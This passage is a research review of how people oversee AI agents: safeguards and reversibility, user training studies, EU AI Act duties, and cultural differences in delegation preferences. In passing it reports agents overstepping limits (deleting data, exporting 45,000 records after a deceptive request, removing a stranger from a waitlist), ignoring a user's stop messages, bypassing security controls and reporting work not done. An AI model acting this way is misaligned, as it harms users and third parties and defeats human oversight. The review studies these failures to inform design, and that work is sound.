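How well a safeguard protects the user depends on its details. A cap of €20 per purchase would let an agent stuck in a loop spend €1,000 on 50 tickets, while a total cap of €60 would limit her loss to that amount. The software should also make the agent pause after moving, say, 50 emails to the trash, because moving thousands is much more serious than moving one. A ten-minute delay protects her only if she sees the message in that time. If she will be asleep, the agent should hold it until morning.

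Sometimes it is simpler not to give the agent the power to act. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Without access to his card, Operator could only have given him a list of options.

Whether an action can be undone may also change over time. A hotel booking with free cancellation until Wednesday is reversible on Tuesday but may not be on Thursday, so the software has to check the terms when it acts instead of relying on a fixed list. Stopping the agent partway can also leave a traveller without a room, if it has cancelled one hotel but not yet booked the next. A good stop control would show her which steps the agent had finished and which remained.

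No design can undo some actions once they have happened. Nobody can unsend a message that someone has read or make a host forget a passport number. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records in response to a deceptive request, and no backup could make those records confidential again. Restoring data also doesn't undo the harm caused while it was missing. PocketOS got its database back, but its customers had already spent their Saturday facing drivers whose bookings they couldn't find.

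The person harmed may never have used the agent. One agent, while exploring a gym's booking system for its user, removed another member from a waiting list and then reported that it couldn't put them back. A refund or compensation may help, but neither reverses the action. Useful safeguards have to work beforehand, such as denying the agent permission, delaying the action or letting a person reject it.

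## Teaching people to use agents: first-time users and the European literacy duty

Lemkin, Crane and Yue all worked in technology, yet each lacked one piece of knowledge that would have helped. Yue, for example, did not know the exact message that would have stopped the agent. First-time users know much less, so it seems natural to teach them before they delegate anything important.

### Thirty-one people and their first agent

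Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, examined whether ordinary people can use agents for the things companies advertise. They identified three broad uses in the marketing of 102 products: operating other software, producing things such as slides or websites, and researching and advising. They turned these into three respective tasks, which were to plan a three-day holiday with flights and a place to stay, make slides for a ten-minute talk, and find the best way to spend $2,000 on one's own development.

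Thirty-one people in the US had 20 minutes for each of two tasks and talked through what they were thinking. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. They worked with OpenAI's Operator and with Manus, a general-purpose agent. Both control a computer that the user can watch and take over.

Most participants completed their tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be easy, and most liked the agents. Average scores on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and the task. Yet 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a bot. When this happened, Operator generally froze without showing an error message. According to Shome and colleagues, many people didn't notice anything had gone wrong, though the researchers give no count. "I didn't realize it was failing," said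 one participant, who attributed this to not knowing the product.

Other participants blamed their computers' security settings, their own mistakes, or websites that didn't work with Operator. The last guess was close to the truth when a site had blocked the agent. The interviewer occasionally asked participants what they thought was happening. Without these questions, people outside a study may well take longer to notice.

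Participants also misunderstood their own part in the work. Some had assumed that Operator could make slides by itself. When it asked them to press "Take Over", sign in to Google Slides and hand control back, they thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves. One complained, "you're throwing the job back at me." Others typed only the first step of a task, intending to give the next one later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Still others laboured over the first prompt because they thought everything depended on it.

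Experience with chatbots may have contributed to these mistakes. A poor prompt that a chatbot user could fix with another message can set off a long series of actions when given to an agent. But nobody in the study did the tasks with a chatbot, so we can't tell from it which problems are specific to agents.

Teaching would easily fix some of this, since one sentence is enough to explain "Take Over". It wouldn't solve the problem of the frozen screen, because a user who has learned that agents sometimes freeze still can't tell whether this one is stuck or slow. Shome and colleagues recommend that agents show whether work is finished, blocked or uncertain, and doubt that more capable users and models will make such controls unnecessary.

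### What people learn from failures

Perhaps people simply need to see an agent fail a few times. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for this in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They used 163,487 Reddit posts to list 23 ways agents depart from users' expectations, such as ignoring an instruction or reporting work they haven't done. They then showed 73 experienced users five short scenarios each. For each one, participants said whether the failure had ever happened to them and rated, from 1 to 5, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

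People who found a failure plausible but hadn't experienced it rated it 0.48 points less noticeable than people who had experienced it. Across the 23 kinds of failure, those rated more serious also tended to be rated harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability). Bypassing a security control, for example, was rated both serious and hard to notice.

People can report only the failures they noticed, so the gap that Mittal and colleagues found doesn't show that experience teaches people what to look for. Suppose an agent bypasses a security control on Priya's computer and on Tom's, and only Priya notices. Priya says that this has happened to her and is fairly easy to spot. Tom says that it has never happened to him and sounds hard to spot. Their answers show the same gap, although neither of them has learned anything from experience. The ratings are also opinions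 about how easy a failure is to notice, not tests of whether people notice it.

Participants' memories were patchy too. Before showing them any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked them to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of this kind, and together they covered 14 of the 23 failures. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, but 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had encountered it. A short list of concrete failures might therefore help even experienced users by reminding them of failures they have seen and forgotten.

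People who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and were more willing to delegate again. This may be sensible if they have found ways to cope. One participant, for example, now reviews every change before accepting it rather than trusting the agent's summary.

However, use alone doesn't seem to produce calibrated trust. In the plan-editing experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, people with more experience of AI assistants had slightly worse calibrated trust in the agent's results. The correlation was only −0.195, so experience accounts for about 4% of the variation, but the result gives no sign that practice improves calibration. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often than beginners, but they also approve its actions automatically in more of their sessions.

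### Lessons about AI in general

AI literacy means understanding what an AI system can do and where it fails well enough to use it with sound expectations. Most experiments on teaching it have used chatbots or simulated advice, so they show how people treat answers but don't show how people supervise an agent that acts.

The simplest way to teach people about an AI tool is to give them something to read. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly gave 36 Estonian school-leavers one of two texts. The control text introduced ChatGPT in general terms. The longer text, which took about four minutes to read, also explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles, each shown with ChatGPT's answer, which was right for four puzzles and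 wrong for the other four.

| Text | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Good decisions, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 5.0 |
| AI-literacy lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 4.6 |

A good decision here means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The fall in right answers accepted is statistically significant, but the fall in wrong answers accepted could easily be chance. The lesson seems to have made pupils more suspicious of all answers, and it left them slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. With 36 pupils, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but it gives no reason to expect one.

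A longer lesson with practice did better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned why chatbots make mistakes, then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a useful answer, judging the answer and trying again. Two days later they worked on six science problems with a chatbot, each with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts left out something important.

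Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the vague prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who hadn't. When they did accept one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also scored modestly higher on the problems and judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, whereas the Estonian pupils had only become more wary.

The comparison has weaknesses. School timetables decided which classes attended, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test. The test came only two days later, so it can't show how long the habits lasted. Pupils' own ratings of their attitudes to AI and of how well they monitor their thinking didn't reliably predict how they behaved, so questionnaires may be a poor way to measure literacy.

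In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had adults play the part of a language model. Players predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and chose the reply that would earn the higher reward. These tasks simplify the stages of a model's training. A control group watched a video about the history of AI instead. The 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to a children's charity, give money for no stated reason or pick a hotel marked "Featured".

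The game made players' odds of being persuaded 42% lower than the control group's. For example, if half the control group had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been. The result is only just statistically significant. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so a survey of trust would not have detected the game's effect on behavior.

Refusing more often doesn't necessarily mean choosing well, because one of the three requests came from a real charity. Among people who paid, the players gave more to the charity than the control group did, and less to the chatbot with no cause. That suggests some discernment, but Fan and colleagues don't report a test of whether these differences could be due to chance.

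### When knowledge is not enough

Far longer training also leaves people vulnerable to AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions if they wished. In one of the trial's two conditions, the researchers had planted serious errors in those suggestions, and the doctors who received them reasoned significantly worse. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, according to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

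People who know a subject well can still be misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The review calls this automation bias, the standard term for the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it.

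Knowing more about AI may bring some false confidence. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. This compares different people, so it doesn't show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident.

### Knowing where one agent fails

General lessons teach people that AI makes mistakes, but a more specific lesson would teach them where a particular system goes wrong, for example that an agent is good at finding flights but bad at visa rules. Lee and See would call this specificity.

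In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tried such a lesson with 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. For each of 20 exam questions, participants said whether they would use an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to answer it. They then read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at predicting when the model would be wrong.

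The study had no control group, and seeing the questions twice may have improved people's scores. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary maths, but the lesson lowered accuracy on some other topics. On machine learning questions it fell from 50% to 8%, apparently because people applied a description to questions it didn't fit.

In an earlier study, Hussein Mozannar, who later worked on Magentic-UI, and colleagues taught people the same failure patterns, but this did not increase the number of questions that people and the model together answered correctly. Stringham and colleagues point out that the two results are compatible. Someone may know that the model will get a question wrong and still be unable to answer it. Unlike an exam candidate, an agent's user can often look up the answer. For example, a traveller who knows that her agent misreads visa rules can check them on the consulate's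 website.

This kind of knowledge also goes out of date. On one set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five weak topics that accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while the newer GPT-4o had one, accounting for 11.2%. As a model improves, its errors become rarer and more scattered, and a short list of things to avoid covers fewer of them. A user who learned last year's list may keep avoiding tasks the agent now does well.

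### Practice at catching errors

People can know that a system makes errors, and even where it makes them, yet still be bad at catching one in front of them. Practice with feedback should help, but four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) show that much depends on what people practise on.

In the third, students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Some then discussed four of them with an AI assistant that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Half of these students found out the correct answer after each conversation. Finally, the assistant tried to talk them out of a correct answer they had been, on average, 95% sure of. The table shows how often it succeeded.

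| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students didn't learn them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. In an earlier experiment, students who got no feedback said afterwards that the always-wrong assistant had erred more often than the always-right one. They had some idea of its quality but didn't act on it, since it persuaded them about as often on the last question (89% against 90%).

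Feedback protected students from an assistant that was always wrong. But students who had seen a good assistant be right four times gave up their own correct answers far more often than students who had never learned how good it was. From the feedback, they learned how reliable the assistant was on average, which is what Cleo knew about her bookings, and they relied on it when they should have trusted themselves.

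Good agents are right most of the time, so ordinary use resembles the 67% cell. Someone whose agent books 30 trips correctly sees only good results and learns to stop checking. Yue's weeks with a small test inbox had the same effect. People need practice that includes errors to learn to catch them. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had such practice, and they fixed more silent errors after seeing their results.

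The maker of a travel-booking agent could offer a practice session at low cost. The agent would book three imaginary weekend trips, get the dates of one wrong, and then show the user where the mistake was. The session would have to use mistakes that the agent really makes, or it would train people to look in the wrong place. It could also let users try the stop button once before they need it.

### What European law requires

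The European Union made AI literacy a legal duty before much of this evidence existed. Article 4 of its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has applied since 2 February 2025. It required companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them to take measures "to their best extent" so that staff and others who operate the systems for them have enough AI literacy. The level needed depends on those people's knowledge and training, the setting, and whom the system will affect.

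This article applies to a travel company whose staff book clients' trips with an agent, but it doesn't help someone in Europe who lets one of OpenAI's Dots book her own holiday. She isn't on OpenAI's staff, and the Act defines a "deployer" as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, excluding personal, non-professional use. The article would not have entitled the 31 beginners in Shome and colleagues' study to a lesson either.

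In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to lighten the duty in its Digital Omnibus package. Companies would no longer have to teach their staff, but the Commission and the member states would encourage them to. The EU's data-protection authorities objected in January 2026 that this encouragement should supplement the duty, not replace it. The dispute matters most to employees, because an employer that is only encouraged to train them can decline. It changes little for people who use agents at home, because both the duty and the proposed encouragement concern staff.

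Article 14, on human oversight, goes further by requiring makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable those people to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 obliges organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

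This would have covered much of what went wrong in the incidents with deleted data if the article had applied to those agents, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These are mainly safety components of regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, and systems intended for certain listed uses, such as hiring, grading students, managing critical infrastructure and rating loan applicants. The adviser in He and colleagues' loan experiment would therefore probably count if a bank used it, but the list doesn't cover assistants that book flights or tidy an inbox.

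The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, not on how much damage it could do. Article 14 may therefore not cover an agent that can erase a hard drive, even though it covers a program that only ranks job applicants. This is because the Act's list concentrates on decisions that affect the safety and rights of people who didn't choose the system. But consumer agents can also harm such people, like the gym member who lost a place on a waiting list.

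Article 14 does not yet apply, even to the systems it covers. It was originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. In 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start to the availability of technical standards, with final deadlines. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed instead on fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

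When the article does apply, its clause on automation bias may be its weakest part. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which some participants received a warning about the AI's mistakes. In the first two, warned participants followed wrong recommendations less. In the third, the warning didn't stop them from following wrong suggestions while the AI was helping, but they copied its errors less when they worked alone afterwards. The doctors with 20 hours of training had presumably heard of the problem as well. A company can easily document awareness with a slide or a signed form, but a regulator would learn more from a test with planted errors.

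### Who should carry the burden

This teaching may look like a way of making users responsible for the product's faults. Once a company has warned people that its agent makes mistakes, it can say that anyone who loses data should have checked. A two-hour workshop for 10 million Muse account holders would also take 20 million hours, while a few programmers could add the message "this website has blocked me" in a few days.

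After Yue's messages failed to stop her agent, OpenClaw's developers broadened the stop command. This helped everyone who installed the new version, whereas clearer instructions would have helped only the people who read them. Whenever developers can fix a fault this way, teaching people to work around it is a poor substitute. Mittal and colleagues find that users already do much of the work of dealing with agents' faults, discarding an agent's work and redoing it themselves.

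Even so, there is a case for educating users. No designer can know which of a traveller's emails she would hate to lose. She has to decide what to hand over, and she can't decide sensibly without some idea of what the agent will do with it. Users also need to understand the controls. "Take Over" was a reasonable feature, but it confused people who didn't know what it was for.

Educating users need not relieve makers of responsibility. Users can learn where an agent fails only if someone has tested it and published the results in a form they can use. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that a benchmark score of 85% means little to an everyday user, and suggests plain reports of how a model can be expected to behave. Makers are best placed to write these reports because they see far more of an agent's failures than any customer does. Articles 14 and 26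 divide the work similarly. The maker must build a system that people can oversee, and the organisation using it must find and train those people.

At home, the traveller has no employer to train her. If the agent's maker gives her neither a clear display nor a lesson, she will learn about the agent from the mistakes she notices.

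## How culture and social setting change what users want from an agent

Designers of a display or a lesson for the traveller have to guess what she wants from her agent. She may want to approve each booking herself or let the agent take the lead. Researchers have mostly studied users in Western countries, and people elsewhere may want something different.

### Control and connection in three groups

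Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, compared what European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people wanted from AI. They started from a theory in cultural psychology that people in some cultures tend to see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings, while people in others tend to see themselves as connected to their surroundings and shaped by them. The researchers expected the first outlook to make people want control over AI and the second to make them want a connection with it. They expected European Americans to lean towards the first outlook, Chinese people towards the second, and African Americans to draw on both.

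The main study analysed answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each read about one imagined future AI, such as one that manages a home, improves teamwork or monitors endangered animals. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it is for people to control what this AI does, and how important it is to have "a sense of connection" with it. They also made nine choices between a passive and an active AI, such as one with "little autonomy" and one with autonomy.

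| | European American | African American | Chinese | Variation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Active options chosen, out of 9 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 33% |

The last column gives the effect size (eta squared), the share of variation in people's answers that lies between the groups. For control it is only 5%, and the rest is variation among people in the same group. In a randomly chosen pair of one European American and one Chinese participant, the European American would value control more about 65% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The Chinese participant would value connection more about 79% of the time.

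The Chinese group therefore cared somewhat less about control, but its average was still well above the midpoint of 3 and almost as high as its average for connection. The groups differed more over what the AI itself should be like. An AI with autonomy appealed to 76% of the Chinese participants, 48% of the African Americans and 28% of the European Americans. Even so, a company that set an agent's autonomy by nationality would choose wrongly for about a quarter of the Chinese and European American groups.

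The samples differed in more than culture. The Chinese participants were younger, more often male and higher on their country's income scale, though the differences between groups remained when Ge and colleagues adjusted for this. They also answered in Chinese, in which a word like "control" may have different connotations. A tendency to avoid the ends of the scale could explain their lower rating for control, but not their rating for connection, which was further from the midpoint than the European Americans' rating.

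A more serious limitation is that nobody in the study used an AI. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether these preferences predict what people do. Someone who likes the idea of an autonomous home AI may still want to approve its payments.

### What later studies add

Other research supports the finding about connection. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) analysed about a million social media discussions and found that people in China described chatbots and voice assistants more warmly, while people in the US saw them more as tools. *AI and Culture*, a review by Barnes, Zhang and Valenzuela (2024), suggests that people with an individualist outlook may be more likely to see AI as separate from themselves and as a threat to their autonomy.

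But countries don't divide neatly into East and West. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes. People in Japan and South Korea, like those in the US and Germany, found it less humanlike than people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil did. (China was not among the ten.)

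In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, the researchers gave some chatbots a human name, a casual tone and a warmer manner. These changes didn't raise trust everywhere, and a design that raised trust or engagement in one country could lower it in another. According to the paper's abstract, the design made the chatbot seem more human in every country, but the increase was statistically significant only in Brazil, Germany and the US. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects in Egypt, India and Japan.

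Surveys about agents suggest that people in many places want to keep the final say. Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* reports that 77% of 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan wanted a human to approve an agent's actions beforehand, and only one in ten were comfortable with full independence. TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* reports that 9% of consumers in an Accenture survey would let an agent shop without their approval. That survey included 25,590 people in 16 countries, according to Chain Store Age. The two surveys asked different questions. Sumsub, which commissioned the first survey, sells identity checks and gains from the conclusion that agents need "verified identity".

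Wanting an agent to ask for approval, as 77% do, is compatible with preferring an AI with autonomy, as 76% of Chinese participants did. A person may like an agent that suggests a trip unprompted and still expect it to ask before it pays.

What users want also depends on the task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked 289 US adults about 45 everyday and work situations and found that how much they wanted to automate varied substantially across areas of life. In their own words, many described an agent that does much of the work while a person makes the final decision. CIP's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes a larger, international forum that brings thousands of people together to discuss how agents should act.

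All of these studies of agents collect opinions. None measured how many mistakes people in different countries caught while supervising the same agent, so they can't show whether culture affects how well people oversee agents.

### What a national trust score leaves out

The largest of the recent trust surveys also didn't include agents as a separate category. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. They asked people how willing they were to rely on an AI system's output and to share information with it. Each person answered about AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in hiring, chosen at random.

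Overall, 46% of people were willing to trust AI. The share was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. By country, it ranged from 79% in Nigeria to 25% in Finland.

A difference in how much Nigerians and Finns trust AI doesn't show that Nigerians trust it too much or that Finns trust it too little. Suppose people in one country accept 79 of an agent's 100 bookings and people in another accept 25. If the agent gets 80 right, the second group rejects at least 55 good bookings, while the first may make almost no mistakes. If the agent gets only 25 right, perhaps because it misreads local websites, the first group accepts at least 54 bad bookings, while the second may make no mistakes. The acceptance rates are the same in both cases, so they can't show which group's trust is better calibrated.

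The survey offers even less evidence than this example, because 79% is a share of people, not of decisions. People in Nigeria and Finland may also have had different systems in mind, and they have different alternatives to AI. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may be more useful in emerging economies because it can fill gaps in services, such as a shortage of doctors. Fok and Weld's standard compares the AI with what a person could do without it. By that standard, someone with no doctor nearby may be right to rely on a system that a patient in Helsinki should ignore.

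These scores also shouldn't be treated as fixed national traits. In Japan, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 43% in 2022 to 21% in 2024, though the surveys used different people each time. A culture is unlikely to change that much in two years, so it is more likely that people's experience of AI and the news about it had changed.

Online surveys also miss people who are offline. EY (2026), another consultancy, warns that its results for India, mainland China, Brazil and Japan represent internet users, not the whole population. Gillespie and colleagues matched their samples to each country's population by age, gender and region, but 92% of their Nigerian respondents used AI at least every few months, which suggests that sample was unusually well connected.

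Differences within the survey's population were also large, which a national average doesn't show. People with high incomes were about twice as likely to trust AI as people with low incomes. They were also more likely to have had some AI training (70% against 18%) and to think existing regulation is sufficient (69% against 28%).

### Whom the research represents

Much of what designers know about explaining AI to users comes from a narrow group of people. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022. Almost half (99) didn't report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 (81.3%) had tested only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Depending on who took part in the other 99, the share across all 206 studies could be anywhere from 42% to 90%.

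In 193 of the 206 papers (93.7%), the researchers showed no awareness that culture might limit how widely their results apply. Of the 107 papers that reported participants' origins, 75 contained conclusions about "users" or "people" in general, and 63 of those 75 had only Western participants. One sweeping sentence was enough for a paper to be counted among the 75, and some researchers may have written "users prefer" as shorthand for the users they tested.

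Peters and Carman also give a reason why culture might matter. In psychological studies, people in the US tended to explain someone's behaviour by that person's beliefs or character, while people in countries such as India, South Korea and China more often pointed to roles, norms and circumstances. Most explanations of AI resemble the first kind. For example, an agent might tell the traveller it was 90% confident she would like the 11:40 flight. An explanation of the second kind would be that her employer's travel policy rules out the earlier flight.

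Peters and Carman found no study that tested whether people in different cultures respond differently to these two kinds of explanation. The psychological studies were about human behaviour, and people may not expect the same from software. The second explanation also has an advantage unrelated to culture, because the traveller can look up the policy.

Studies of agents have also used narrow groups of participants. Participants in the plan-editing experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju were proficient English speakers aged 18 to 50. All 12 people in the first Magentic-UI study worked for one large technology company. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of how people delegate tasks to OpenClaw, selected 20 participants who had all used ChatGPT and had the technical skills to work with the agent.

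How much a narrow sample matters depends on the finding. When technology workers who are familiar with agents overlook an invented ticket price, beginners are unlikely to do better, so the narrow sample strengthens the warning. But if the same workers prefer one summary to another, their preference is weak evidence of what a retired teacher in Cairo would find clear.

### Language, disability, rank and shared devices

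Two people from the same country may need different things from an agent, for example because they speak different languages. The AI company Cohere (2026) reports that people using AI in languages such as Egyptian Arabic, Korean and Croatian often got Western accounts of historical events that overlooked their own cultures' perspectives. Language also affects how well users can oversee an agent. A traveller who reads little English can compare two prices in an English trace, but she may miss the sentence stating that a fare is non-refundable. The plan-editing experiment can't show how often this happens, because everyone in it was proficient in English.

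A control that works as designed can still be useless to a disabled user. Magentic-UI lets users check an action by opening a screenshot, which doesn't help a blind user unless the software also describes the image. CowPilot shows each action for up to five seconds before taking it, which may be too short for someone who needs longer to read or press a key. The studies of these two tools were not designed to measure such problems, so the success rates they report may not hold for disabled users.

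At work, the person supervising an agent may not be free to overrule it. A junior employee whose manager expects 50 invoices an hour may approve payments she doubts, so her approval shows that she relies on the agent but not that she trusts it. In the Melbourne survey, half of employees felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI, and over half avoided revealing when they had used it. An employee who hides her use of an agent can't easily ask a colleague to check its work. These survey answers concern AI at work in general. An experiment on agents would have to vary the pressure from managers to show how much that pressure changes what people approve.

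On a shared device, a transparent agent can expose one user's private information to the others. Suppose a woman asks an agent on the family tablet to book a medical appointment. A detailed trace of the agent's actions helps her check the booking, but it also shows the appointment to anyone else who uses the tablet. If the agent remembers her preferences, it may apply them to her son's trip. He may also approve a payment from her card. Designers usually assume that one person sees the trace, gives permission and pays, but in a household these may be three different people. Separate profiles would help if the family used them.

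### Trusting the people behind the agent

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) argues that researchers misidentify what users of AI systems trust. It describes trust as accepting that another party could hurt you while expecting them to behave honestly and responsibly. On this view, people who use an AI system enter into an indirect relationship with its developers, the organisation that deploys it and the lawmakers who oversee it. They trust this whole arrangement, including the professionals and the means of holding someone to account.

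Amugongo and colleagues draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. They want developers to work with communities long term, and to record whom they consulted and how those people's values shaped the system. A certificate or an explanation is not enough if the people affected had no say and have nowhere to complain.

People who have experienced surveillance, discrimination or exclusion can reasonably distrust a new system from the same institutions, even if it meets every formal standard. Amugongo and colleagues call such distrust a "legitimate response to structural injustice". A designer who treats it as a misunderstanding and adds a friendlier explanation would be trying to talk people out of a sound judgement.

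This possibility also complicates the results of Ge and colleagues, who interpret African Americans' answers as a mixture of two cultural outlooks. The researchers asked participants about age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but not about past treatment by institutions. Some participants may have wanted control over AI because of that treatment, and the study can't separate this explanation from the cultural one.

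Who provides the agent matters to some users. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) asked people about agents that would represent them in household energy matters. Most liked the idea, and one would be "quite happy to let AI go ahead" and find the best tariff. But some doubted agents offered by self-interested parties such as energy suppliers. This doubt is reasonable, because a supplier earns more when a customer stays on an expensive tariff, and a more accurate agent could serve the supplier's interest even better. All participants at first wanted an agent that acted only with explicit permission, though some could imagine giving it more independence as they came to trust it.

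Remedies for mistakes also affect whether a user should rely on an agent. Suppose an agent makes a €300 mistake in one booking out of 100, which costs an average of €3 per booking. If each booking saves the traveller time she values at €2, she should book by hand. If the seller refunds nine out of ten such mistakes, the average cost falls to 30 cents and she should use the agent. Two travellers can therefore have equally well-calibrated trust in the same agent and still make opposite choices because only one of them can get her money back.

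The Melbourne survey offers some statistical support for the institutional view. Gillespie and colleagues modelled how trust in AI relates to four factors. Confidence in institutions and existing safeguards had the largest weight (0.62), followed by expected benefits (0.23), AI literacy (0.11) and perceived risks (−0.08). But the survey can't establish causation, and its questions overlap, since believing that companies use AI in the public interest is close to trusting AI.

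Confidence in the government's use of AI doesn't alone predict a country's trust in AI. In Spain, at least half of people had little confidence in their government's use of AI, yet just over half trusted AI. In Finland, fewer than half lacked that confidence, but trust in AI was the lowest of any country.

Amugongo and colleagues also take the relational account too far when they deny that trustworthiness can be a property of a system. An agent that deletes the wrong drive once in 100 sessions is less trustworthy than one that does so once in a million, regardless of who made it or how good relations with the developer are.

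### Needs that everyone shares

Someone who puts reliability first could accept all these differences and still doubt that they should delay the release of agents. People from different cultures may disagree about how warm or independent an agent should be, but nobody wants one that ignores an order to stop. On this view, developers should first give everyone a working stop button, a way to undo mistakes and an agent that rarely makes them.

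The surveys mostly support this. In the Melbourne study, 84% of people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if a human could correct, override or challenge it. Across all the safeguards Gillespie and colleagues asked about, support ranged from 69% in Japan to 89% in Türkiye and Nigeria, a much narrower range than for trust itself. It is easy to agree that a safeguard sounds good, so these figures don't show that people would use an override or accept a slower agent in return. But the harm in the deletion incidents, such as the one in which Summer Yue's agent ignored her messages, didn't depend on anyone's culture.

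Users all need to be able to stop an agent, but what makes that possible can differ between them. OpenClaw's developers had to add stop phrases in several languages, because an English command protects only people who know it. A blind user must be able to find the stop button with a screen reader. A junior employee needs her manager's permission to press it when there are still 30 invoices to pay.
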